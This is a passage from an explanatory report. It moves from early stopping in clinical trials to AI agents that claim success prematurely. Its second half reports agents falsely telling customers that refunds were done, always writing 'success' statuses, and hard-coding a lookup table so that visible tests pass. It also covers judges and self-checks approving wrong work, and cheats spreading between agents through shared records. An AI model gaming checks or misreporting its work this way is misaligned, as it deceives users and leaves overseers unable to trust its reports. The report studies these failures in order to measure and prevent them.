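Both boundaries assume evenly spaced looks, but committees meet on calendar dates, and patients don't enrol at a steady rate. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed treating the 5% error as a budget (statisticians call it alpha). The protocol specifies how much of the budget the trial may have spent once it has collected a share *s* of the planned data. A common choice that behaves like O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is

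*α*(*s*) = 2[1 − Φ(1.96/√*s*)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

If the committee first meets with 40% of the data, the formula allows it to spend 0.19%, which gives a threshold of *z* = 3.10. If it next meets at 70%, the total allowance is 1.9%, leaving about 1.7% for that look. The statistician then finds the threshold that a useless treatment would have a 1.7% chance of crossing for the first time at that meeting. The allowance reaches the full 5% by the end. The committee can move its meetings or add one without breaking the guarantee, as long as the results don't prompt the change.

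### Why a stopped trial overstates the effect

A stopping boundary limits the chance that a useless treatment will look effective, but it doesn't correct the estimated size of the effect. The trials that stop early are mostly the ones where chance has made the treatment look better than it is.

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points more than a placebo, and researchers plan a trial with about an 80% chance of detecting this. They analyze the data halfway through and again at the end, using an O'Brien–Fleming boundary. The halfway threshold is *z* = 2.80, which corresponds to an estimated effect of 7.1 points, so any trial that stops early for benefit overstates the effect by at least 40%. If many teams ran this trial, their average results would be as follows.

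| Trials | Share of trials | Average estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped halfway | 21% | 8.5 points |
| Completed | 79% | 4.5 points |
| All, counted equally | 100% | 5.4 points |
| All, weighted by number of patients | 100% | 5.0 points |

If the stopped trials had continued, their remaining patients would have shown the true effect of 5 points on average. The estimate would have fallen from 8.5 to about 6.7, still too high but much closer to 5.

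The drug in this example does work, so stopping early can mislead only about the size of its benefit. When few of the drugs tested are effective, a larger share of early stops are for drugs that don't work. If one drug in ten works as well as this one and the rest do nothing, about 10% of the trials stopped for benefit at the halfway look are of useless drugs. With the ordinary threshold of 1.96 at that look, 31% would be.

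### Bassler's comparison of stopped and completed trials

The true effect of a treatment is rarely known, so Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, measured the exaggeration by comparing stopped trials with completed trials of the same treatments. They started with 195 trials that had stopped early for benefit and looked for systematic reviews of the same questions. Reviewers who couldn't see the results then judged which of almost 2,500 other trials were similar enough to compare. This left 91 stopped trials and 424 completed ones, covering 63 questions.

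Bassler and colleagues compared relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome in the treatment group divided by the risk in the control group. For each question, they divided the relative risk in the stopped trials by that in the completed ones. The average ratio was 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.77. If a treatment reduces risk by 20% in completed trials, a ratio of 0.71 means a reduction of about 43% in stopped trials. On 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials taken together showed no statistically significant benefit. Some of those treatments may still work, since a small benefit can easily fail to reach significance.

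The exaggeration was larger in trials with fewer events, meaning outcomes such as deaths or heart attacks. Bassler and colleagues give ratios of 0.37 for trials with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 for 200 to 500 and 0.88 for more than 500. Each figure covers only questions whose ratio fell within a certain range, such as below 0.5 for the smallest trials, so it is not an average for all trials of that size. Pooling the published results for every question, with the same kind of statistical model, gives a ratio that rises less steeply with the number of events.

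| Events in the stopped trials | Questions | Published ratio (selected questions) | Ratio for all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 200 | 46 | 0.37 | about 0.63 |
| 200–500 | 12 | 0.65 | about 0.77 |
| More than 500 | 5 | 0.88 | about 0.89 |

Estimates of benefit are still more inflated in small trials than in large ones, but by less than the published figures suggest. Most trials stopped early are small. *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* (2005), an earlier review summarized in *The orthopaedic trauma literature*, covered 143 trials. The median trial had recorded only 66 events when it stopped, and the median reduction in risk was 47%.

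Formal stopping rules did not adequately protect against exaggerated effects. About three-quarters of the 91 stopped trials had such a rule, but once Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number of events, the effects in those trials were not clearly less exaggerated than in trials without one. The researchers recommend rules that require a large number of events before a trial can stop.

### The statisticians' objections

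Four groups replied, some of them sharply, in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010), an exchange of letters in *JAMA*. Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor called it a logical error to compare stopped trials with completed ones. They argued that a trial stops early because its results are good, so the comparison is like moving the patients who did well into the treatment group afterwards and then announcing that the treatment works.

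Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes made the related argument that bias is a property of a procedure, and that a procedure that sometimes stops early has little bias when all its results are counted. They compared selecting only the stopped trials to selecting only the completed trials with the largest effects. They also warned that leaving stopped trials out of a systematic review would create substantial bias.

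The blood pressure example supports them on both points. Every team followed an accepted rule, yet the stopped trials showed almost twice the effect of the completed ones, so a ratio well below 1 in Bassler's comparison isn't evidence of bad practice. Weighting all the trials by their number of patients gives exactly 5.0 points, while leaving out the stopped trials gives 4.5. Manjula Schou and Ian Marschner also concluded in 2013 that early stopping isn't a substantive source of bias in meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials.

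But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a new drug often has only one trial to go on. If it stopped early, she sees an estimate of 8.5 points. Other trials would bring the average down to 5, but she doesn't have their results, and they may not have been run yet. In their reply to the letters, Gordon Guyatt, Dirk Bassler and Victor Montori added that those trials may never happen, because a published success can discourage researchers from starting or finishing them. Their group later designed a study of this effect, *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial stopped early for benefit*.

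Guyatt, Bassler and Montori also pointed to a second comparison from the original study. Comparing the stopped trials with all trials, including the stopped ones, gave a ratio of 0.85 instead of 0.71. This avoids much of the problem that the critics identified, but it may understate the exaggeration if unfavourable trials went unpublished. Guyatt and his colleagues accept that the right figure could be either of these or something in between. Even a ratio of 0.85 would make a 20% reduction in risk look like a 32% one.

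Another objection is that the trials may not have been comparable. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney, of the US National Cancer Institute, examined the results for the breast cancer drug trastuzumab. Two of the three completed trials in that comparison had treated cancer that had already spread, whereas the stopped trials had treated patients after surgery. The one completed trial of patients after surgery found a slightly larger benefit than the stopped trial they examined. They also described an oesophageal cancer trial that compared radiotherapy plus chemotherapy with radiotherapy alone and stopped with only 90 evaluable patients. After three years, 30% of the patients given both treatments were alive, compared with none of those given radiotherapy alone. Completed trials found similar benefits.

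Guyatt and colleagues answered that the average ratio for all the cancer and blood disease trials in the study was 0.75, close to the overall figure, so these examples don't show that cancer trials are exempt.

Three of the critics, Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming, agreed that a trial stopped for benefit tends to overestimate the effect, but said that statistical methods can correct for this, though researchers use them too rarely. They thought such a modest, correctable error should have little influence on whether to stop a trial. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, studied the size of the correction by simulating a million trials, where the true benefit is known. Any such correction depends on how common large effects are assumed to be, and they assumed that only 1% of drugs work as well as the blood thinner warfarin.

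### The cost of delay

While a trial continues, patients in its control group and outside the trial go without a treatment that may be better. Korn and colleagues add that an early result lets researchers start testing the treatment in combination with others and at earlier stages of the disease. For life-threatening diseases such as cancer, they think these benefits outweigh not knowing exactly how well the treatment works.

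In *Ethical issues in stopping randomized trials early because of apparent benefit*, Mueller, Montori and colleagues argue that stopping early has serious ethical problems of its own, because it produces inflated estimates. Bassler and colleagues emphasize future patients, who may number in the millions and need accurate information about benefits and harms. A drug with unpleasant side effects might be worth taking if it halves the risk of a stroke, but not if it cuts the risk by only a tenth.

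Whether to stop a trial early can depend on how much the drug helps, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 10,000 people a year develop a disease that kills 20% of them, and that finishing a trial would take one more year and settle whether a drug works. The interim results leave a 10% chance that it doesn't. If the drug works, it cuts the death rate to 15%, so a year's delay leads to 500 more deaths. If it doesn't work and the trial stops early, doctors will prescribe it for ten years before anyone finds out, and its side effects will kill 1% of patients, or 1,000 people. On average, finishing the trial would therefore lead to 450 more deaths from the delay (90% of 500) and prevent 100 from side effects (10% of 1,000), so the committee should stop. If the drug only cut the death rate to 19.5%, the delay would lead to 45 more deaths on average, and finishing the trial would be better.

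### What regulators ask for

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry, released a draft guideline on trials that can change course in response to interim results. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) recognizes that early stopping can spare patients an inferior control treatment, but it calls for "highly persuasive results" in both the size of the effect and the strength of the evidence. It also says researchers should specify the stopping boundary beforehand and plan to estimate the effect in a way that adjusts for the interim analyses.

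The draft also limits how early a trial can stop, whatever the *z*-value. A short trial with few patients may establish that a drug works but miss a rare or slow side effect, so the first interim analysis should come late enough to assess safety properly. This matters especially for preventive vaccines and for long-term treatments of conditions that aren't life-threatening. After stopping a trial early, researchers should report both the interim result and a second analysis that includes the data that arrived in the meantime. If the estimate has changed enough to affect the balance of benefits and risks, they should investigate why.

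Existing regional guidance remains valid until ICH adopts a final version of E20. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that drug companies generally praised the draft but objected that it requires more justification for adaptive designs than for fixed ones. Reporting standards have also tightened. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomized trials, asks researchers to disclose why a trial stopped early and who made the decision. It warns that unplanned looks at the data after very few events are likely to coincide with a random extreme.

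### Stopping for harm or futility

Committees generally need less evidence to stop a trial for apparent harm than for apparent benefit. When a trial stops for benefit, the evidence has to be strong enough to convince doctors to change what they do, while stopping a trial of an unapproved drug for harm leaves practice as it was. Continuing that trial until the harm is beyond doubt would injure participants to prove something few people need to know. If the treatment is already in wide use, however, patients outside the trial would benefit from firm evidence that it is dangerous. Bassler and colleagues also note that estimates of harm can be exaggerated in the same way as estimates of benefit.

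A committee can also stop a trial for futility, when it is unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end. The usual measure is conditional power, the chance of a significant final result given the data so far. Suppose the blood pressure trial shows a difference of only 1.3 points halfway through. The trial has a 38% chance of succeeding if the true effect is the 5 points the researchers expected, but only a 4% chance if the true effect is 1.3 points. The decision therefore depends heavily on how much the committee still believes the original estimate.

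Stopping for futility can't produce a false claim of benefit, so it doesn't use any of the 5% allowed for false positives. ICH recommends nonbinding futility rules, which a committee may overrule after considering safety and other results. A binding rule lets researchers lower the threshold for success slightly, because it stops some trials of useless treatments that might otherwise have appeared to succeed by chance. But if the committee then continues a trial that should have stopped, the chance of a false positive can exceed 5%.

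A mistaken futility stop can still do harm, because researchers may abandon a treatment that works. An agent in a loop usually tries again after a false failure signal, but a treatment stopped for futility is tested again only if someone is willing to pay for a new trial.

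## How AI agents come to declare success too early

An AI agent's loop usually ends on a signal that the agent produced itself, or on a check that it could see and work towards during the task. Most agents have no equivalent of a clinical trial's independent committee or its stopping boundary, which researchers set beforehand.

### Four completion signals

Most agent loops use the agent's own statement, a status field, passing tests or a model judge's verdict as the signal of success. An agent can get any of these signals without doing the work.

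*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline's agent that told a customer it had updated the reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of this.

In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps, agents fill in a status field with a fixed entry, such as "success" or "fail", when they finish. Advani found that two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they wrote a status, 2,602 times in total, whether or not they had done the task, so their status showed only that they had stopped.

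Passing tests can also be a false sign of success, though they seem more trustworthy because the agent doesn't write the result itself. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to build a compiler, which turns source code into a program the computer can run. The agent ran the test programs through an existing compiler, saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the tests the agent could see and none of the hidden ones.

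A model judge can also approve work despite finding problems in it. An engineer at Anthropic building a system of coding agents saw an early version of its judge find real bugs, decide they weren't important, and approve the work.

### How often failed runs end in a claim of success

Advani's larger data set contains 9,876 recorded runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which models handle customer-service requests. A program compares the final state of the system with the correct one, so the agent's account doesn't affect the score. Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by searching their final messages for claims such as "successfully" and admissions such as "I cannot". A human reader agreed with this sorting on 91.5% of a sample of 200 runs.

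| Setting | Runs | Failed runs | False successes among failures | False successes among all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

Advani reports false success claims as a share of failed runs. These percentages are much higher than the shares of all runs would be, because most runs succeeded. For someone reading an agent's closing message, the useful figure is the share of success claims that are false. That share was about 12% in airline and retail, assuming every successful run ended with a claim of success.

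In telecom, the simulated customer could check the system's state independently of the agent. Advani hypothesizes that this kept false successes rare. But telecom was the only setting where the customer could do this, it produced just 15 false successes, and it may differ from the other settings in other ways.

The models also differed widely. False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In the runs Advani inspected, that model's reasoning explained why an action should have worked without checking whether it had. (A low share means that a model usually admitted its failures. It may still have failed often.)

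On AppWorld, Advani excluded the two designs that always wrote "success" and the runs that ended without a status. Of the 1,879 failed runs that remained, 75.8% had the status "success". The other two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 71% of those statuses were false, while all 454 of their "fail" statuses were correct.

These agents often stopped early on easy tasks. At the lowest difficulty level, they made an average of 23 app calls in runs that ended in a false success, compared with 37 in runs that ended in an admitted failure. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all from 2024 or earlier, so the AppWorld rates are a poor guide to current agents.

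### Judges that mistake confidence for completion

Advani also tested whether a second model, acting as a judge, could spot the false successes, and measured its performance with AUROC. This is the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

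None of five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored above 0.65 on tau2-bench transcripts with any of five prompts. Giving them the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, didn't help. A simple classifier based on a transcript's words and word pairs reached about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data.

The judges seem to have relied on confident language. When Advani compared false successes with admitted failures, the judges rated the admitted failure as more suspicious 70–82% of the time, although both runs had failed. An admission is good evidence of failure, but a false success contains none, so a judge that depends on admissions will miss it.

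Advani used phrases in the closing message to label the false successes, so the classifier might have learned only those phrases. Training it without the closing message lowered its AUROC only from 0.934 to 0.924 on a random split of the runs, which suggests that the rest of the transcript contains nearly as much information as the whole. The classifier scored about 0.7 at best when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, so it does need examples from the same kind of work.

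On AppWorld, the best judge scored 0.54 and the classifier 0.95, but this comparison is much weaker than it looks because it includes no successful runs. The judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task, but they were scored on separating failed runs with the status "success" from failed runs with the status "fail". A perfect judge would answer "no" every time and score 0.5. The classifier learned to predict which status the agent had written, which a monitoring program could read directly.

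With a checklist, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.27, far below 0.5, so it usually rated the runs with a false "success" as more complete than the others. These judges saw only a list of the agent's calls to the apps, with no closing message. Advani attributes such low scores to the judges taking long, complicated sequences of calls as a sign of finished work, even when the agent had only read data.

Advani also reports that a person who reviews the most suspicious 10% of transcripts would find 72% of the false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. This comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage because the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and 45% of the judge's. At 45%, reviewing a tenth of the transcripts would find only about 22% of the false successes even with a perfect judge. AUROC doesn't depend on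 how common false successes are, so the tau2-bench gap between 0.65 and 0.83 is better evidence, though newer judges may narrow it.

### Models that accept their own mistakes

Agents are especially lenient when they grade themselves. The Anthropic engineer found that they tended to praise their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre. One agent, working alone, built an application for making video games. It looked fine until the engineer tried to play a game and found that nothing on the screen responded to the controls. (A later section covers separate evaluators.)

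*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this leniency in six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model first answered a question, then judged its answer in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. With *f* at 0.71, an agent that is right 30% of the time would have a precision of at most 38%, even if the checker accepted every correct answer.

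To test whether models favor their own mistakes or are equally lenient with everyone's, Jin and colleagues had each of six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without saying which model had written them. After they adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each mistake was, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a model that accepts half of another model's mistakes would accept between 70% and 90% of comparable mistakes of its own.

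Models probably accept their own wrong answers because checking an answer often repeats the work of producing it. A model that misread a scan tends to misread it again. When the models answered the question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same answer or a compatible one in 79% of cases. Seeing the correct image didn't help much, since about two-thirds of the false acceptances remained after Jin and colleagues swapped it for a similar image from another case.

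A narrower question worked somewhat better. Jin and colleagues had the model identify one visible detail that would distinguish the accepted answer from a rival, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. This overturned 24% of the false acceptances, but also 12% of the correct ones.

The models accepted wrong answers so readily that most mistakes remained. After five rounds of answering and checking, 67–96% of initially wrong answers, depending on the data set, were still wrong and had been accepted. Only 1.5–5.9% were corrected. Medical images are an unusually hard case, though. The false acceptance rate was 22–34 percentage points lower on everyday images for the five models compared.

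### Tests that cover only part of the task

Tests avoid a model's leniency, but an agent can pass them and still leave much of the task undone. *SpecBench* measures how much agents leave undone on 30 programming tasks, which range from a small program that reads data files to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent sees a written specification and a set of tests that mostly check one feature at a time. Hidden tests then check combinations of the same features without adding requirements, so a program that meets the specification should pass both sets.

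One task is to build a database. The visible tests check separately whether it can join two tables, sort rows into groups, and filter the groups. A hidden test combines all three in a single query. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because it handled each feature in separate code. The grouping code couldn't find columns that the joining code had added.

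Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate was 43–48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests with each of three search methods. The largest gap was 21 points on programs with fewer than 10,000 lines and 100 points on those with more than 25,000, though size explained only a small part of the variation. Features can interact in many more ways in a larger program, and tests of single features cover few of those interactions.

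Zhao and colleagues call this difference a "reward hacking gap", although their inspection found that deliberate cheating, such as the lookup-table compiler, was rare. Usually the agent had built parts that worked separately but failed together, or had missed unusual cases. These mistakes give the loop the same false success signal as cheating does.

The compiler run also shows how keep-best can fail. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program chose the lookup table instead, which couldn't compile anything new, because it scored 97% on the visible tests.

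More attempts didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. Better tests helped on some tasks. When the visible database tests also combined features, the gap on that task fell from 35 points to 9. But the same change raised the gap on the C compiler task by 25 points, because the agent struggled to satisfy more tests that required conflicting changes to tightly connected code.

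### Wrapping up near the context limit

An agent can also stop too early when no checker has made a mistake. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task can fill it. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work when it estimated that it was nearing this limit. They call this behaviour "context anxiety".

Finishing up makes sense for an agent that has no room left, because the value of continuing shrinks to nothing as a budget runs out. But Sonnet 4.5 stopped early even though its software could summarize the earlier conversation to free up space. The engineers therefore started a fresh agent each time, with notes from the previous one.

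Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the fresh starts as "dead weight" with the newer model. Neither account gives a rate for either model, so the size of the problem is unknown. A safeguard against one model's habit can become a burden with no benefit in the next model, so it makes sense to retest them after an upgrade.

### How common early stops are among agent failures

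*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) categorizes the failures of systems in which several language-model agents work together. Four of the categories concern the decision to stop.

| Failure | Share of all recorded failures |
| --- | --- |
| Stopping before the task is complete | 6.2% |
| No check, or an incomplete one | 8.2% |
| A check that approves wrong work | 9.1% |
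| Not recognizing that the task is complete | 12.4% |

Missing and faulty checks together account for 17.3% of failures, almost three times the share caused by stopping too soon. Many of the checks the systems did run were superficial. The most common single failure in the table is the opposite mistake, which the next section covers. The systems used models from around the time of GPT-4o, so the proportions may have changed.

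*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to newer models. Checks that approved wrong work appeared in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Some of this difference is inevitable, because a successful run has no wrong final result to approve. Still, half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs included a faulty check, so a bad check doesn't always ruin the work if the run continues.

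### Overriding the decision to stop

Researchers can test whether a model stops too early by making it continue. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with a technique they call budget forcing. When their model, s1-32B, produces the marker that ends its reasoning and begins its answer, the program deletes the marker, adds the word "Wait", and lets the model continue. In one example, the model had counted two *r*'s in "raspberry" and was about to finish. After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

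The researchers tested the technique on MATH-500, 198 GPQA questions, and the 30 competition mathematics problems in AIME 2024. They also tried deleting the marker without adding a word.

| When the model tries to stop | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Let it stop | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Prevent it twice, add nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Prevent it twice, add "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

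Preventing more stops raised the AIME score to 57%, where it levelled off. When the program intervened too often, the model could fall into repetitive loops.

The rise from 50% to 57% is two more problems out of 30, which could easily be chance. The program also prevented every stop, including those where the model already had the right answer, so each score reflects both the wrong answers it fixed and the right answers it made wrong. The unchanged 93% on MATH-500 could mean that nothing changed or that the gains and losses cancelled out.

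The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that s1-32B stopped too early overall. Extra reasoning alone (the middle row) lowered two of the three scores, while the same number of interventions with "Wait" lowered none. How the model uses the extra time seems to matter more than the time itself.

### Accepted cheats that other agents copy

The loss *V* + *h* covers only the loop where the false success happens. When agents share their work, others can copy the accepted result, and each copy adds its own loss.

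In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied false claims of success in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report that the test was faulty. In this report's notation, *t* is 0, so every "done" is a false success.

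When working alone, 7% of agents running GPT-5.6-luna cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which showed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether it was "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When the record held one accepted cheat rather than none, the share of agents who cheated rose from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6-terra.

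An accepted cheat could spread because its acceptance signals to other agents that cheating is allowed, or because it shows them a method that works. Vaid found evidence for both. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the acceptance mattered. But most agents still copied the cheat, and they had seen working code that passed a test no correct program could pass.

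Catching the cheat afterwards gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the shared record, nearly always labelled "rejected", 59 cheated themselves. A checker with a very low *f* can therefore block delivery of a bad result while other agents still pick up the idea from the record.

Some agents cheated without having seen an example of cheating. When told in their instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not told this. Telling an agent exactly what produces the completion signal can therefore be enough to make it aim for the signal.

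Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty. Warnings worked less well once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted. In a separate team experiment where this happened, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

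Cheating carried over to new problems in some conditions. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, close to that baseline. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

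In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

Every problem in these experiments contained a test that only a cheat could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The results are therefore better evidence of how a false success spreads than of how often one starts in ordinary use. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case in which the agents started the cheating themselves. A shared library automatically stored every accepted proof, and other agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones.

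## When carrying on is the costlier mistake

When an agent is revising one piece of work, a false failure may lead it to break something that was already correct. This weakens the earlier argument that a false failure is the less harmful error because it only causes another attempt. Carrying on can also waste computation, repeat irreversible actions, and prolong work on tasks the agent can't solve.

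### Repair and damage

*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* describes a revising loop with two numbers. The repair rate *r* is the chance that a revision fixes wrong work, and the damage rate *d* is the chance that it spoils correct work. If the current work is correct with probability *b*, one more revision changes that probability by

(1 − *b*)*r* − *bd*

The first term is the expected gain from fixing wrong work, and the second is the expected loss from spoiling correct work. Revising helps only while *b* is below

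*r*/(*r* + *d*)

With *r* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.1, the limit is 0.75. One revision raises the chance that the work is correct from 0.5 to 0.60, but lowers it from 0.9 to 0.84. Repeated revision moves that chance towards the limit from either side, so five rounds in which the agent revises everything take 0.5 to 0.73 and 0.9 to 0.76.

A checker's verdict changes *b* but not the limit. The checker in the running example rejects 10% of correct work and 90% of wrong work, so a rejection divides the odds that the work is correct by nine. If an agent is normally right 90% of the time, its rejected work is still correct half the time, and it should revise. If it is normally right 97% of the time, its rejected work is correct 78% of the time, and it should deliver it anyway. A rejection is even weaker evidence when the checker often rejects correct work. The test suites that GPT-5.6-sol wrote rejected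 about half of all correct patches, so with these repair and damage rates, an agent that is normally right more than 84% of the time should ignore their rejections.

### A stress test for stopping rules

VRR-Stop, the stopping rule in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, applies this comparison in every round. It collects eight separate votes on the current work from the checker and combines them with the agent's usual success rate to estimate *b*. The agent revises again if the expected gain is positive and otherwise delivers the work. The rule needs the checker's error rates, estimated from repeated votes, and *r* and *d*, estimated from at most 300 revisions with known results.

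In the main test, the small model Qwen2.5-3B answered 500 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. As a stress test, the researchers changed a number or a condition in the copy of the problem that the model saw when it revised its answer. The checker and the final grading used the original. The model was therefore often correcting its answer to fit a different problem, which raised *d* to 0.79. With *r* at 0.32, the limit was only 0.29.

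| Policy | Correct at the end | Average number of revisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never revise | 70.0% | 0 |
| Revise until most votes accept | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| VRR-Stop | 72.2% | 0.72 |
| Always revise five times | 11.6% | 5 |

VRR-Stop scored 60.6 percentage points higher than always making five revisions, but only 2.2 points higher than making none, a difference that could be chance. The larger gap mostly reflects how much damage the corrupted revisions did. The same rule scored lower, at 69.4%, when given the true error rates instead of estimates, so some of VRR-Stop's result came from estimation errors that happened to help.

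Without the corruption, *d* was 0.02 and the limit rose to 0.95. In that case, always revising five times raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%, compared with 84.5% for VRR-Stop. Ordinary coding agents seem closer to this case, since few runs in *Termination Lag* permanently lost a correct patch.

A high damage rate can make a false failure cost more than a false success. Suppose an agent must keep revising until its checker accepts, with *h* = 1 and *c* = 0.02 as before. With the running example's checker, *r* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.1, a false success costs 1.56, while a false failure costs only 0.09 because most revisions leave correct work intact. The stress test on another model, Mistral-7B, gave *r* = 0.01, *d* = 0.86, *t* = 0.89 and *f* = 0.71. With those rates, a false failure costs 1.77 and a false success only 0.01, because the loop is almost certain to deliver wrong work in the end. If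 the agent could give up after a rejection, each error would cost 1.

### Rising acceptance and falling quality

People who run such a loop usually see the checker's acceptance rate and not the share of work that is correct. If *Q* is the share that is correct, the acceptance rate is

*f* + (*t* − *f*)*Q*

If *t* is larger than *f* and both stay fixed, acceptance falls when quality falls. But acceptance can rise while quality falls if revision makes wrong work more convincing, which raises *f*. Suppose *t* is 0.82 and *f* is 0.36, about the rates in the GSM8K stress test, and 70% of answers are correct. The checker accepts 68% of them. If revision lowers the correct share to 50% but raises *f* to 0.7, the checker accepts 76%, and the loop appears to be improving.

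The same thing happened to one of the GSM8K answers. The model's first answer, $75, was correct, but only four of eight votes accepted it. The copy of the problem used for revision gave a billing interval of 17 minutes instead of 10, so the model changed its answer to $40, and six votes accepted that. VRR-Stop might not have prevented this. At this test's average rates, an answer with four votes has a 27% chance of being correct, just under the 29% limit, so revising was the right decision on the evidence. In 55% of the 500 problems, a revision turned a correct answer into a wrong one at some point, and a majority of the votes accepted the wrong answer in 24% of those revisions.

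VRR-Stop can fail badly when the votes contain almost no information. Llama-3-8B, used as the checker, accepted 39% of correct answers and 36% of wrong ones. The estimates of its error rates were wrong, and VRR-Stop finished with 22.3% correct, compared with 80.3% for no revision.

For such cases, the researchers designed a fallback, VRR-Guard, which keeps the current best version unless a new one beats it by at least five of the eight votes. It finished with 79.3% correct, compared with about 34% for an ordinary keep-best rule, which takes whichever version has the most votes. Under the five-vote margin, no later version can replace one with four or more votes, so VRR-Guard is nearly the same as not revising. In the uncorrupted test it scored 81.0%, compared with 87.5% for five revisions. The researchers also chose the margin by replaying the same runs, so VRR-Guard may do less well elsewhere.

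### Self-correction without the answers

Early research on language models that review their own answers reported large gains. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced some of those gains to the stopping rule. The earlier researchers had compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the revisions as soon as the two matched. Correct answers were therefore never revised, which amounts to setting *d* to 0. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without the known answers, on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions.

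| Model and test | First answer | Revision, stopping on the known answer | Two revisions, no known answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The models could fix some of their mistakes, but they couldn't identify which answers needed fixing. GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonSenseQA probably has a more specific cause. The wrong options are often loosely relevant to the question, so a request to look for problems may have pushed the model to switch to one of them.

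Newer results are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models revise their answers once, without outside feedback, on up to three benchmarks. Accuracy fell in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark. Two Llama models show why the starting accuracy matters so much:

| Model and test | First-answer accuracy | *r* | *d* | Limit | Change after revision |
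| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
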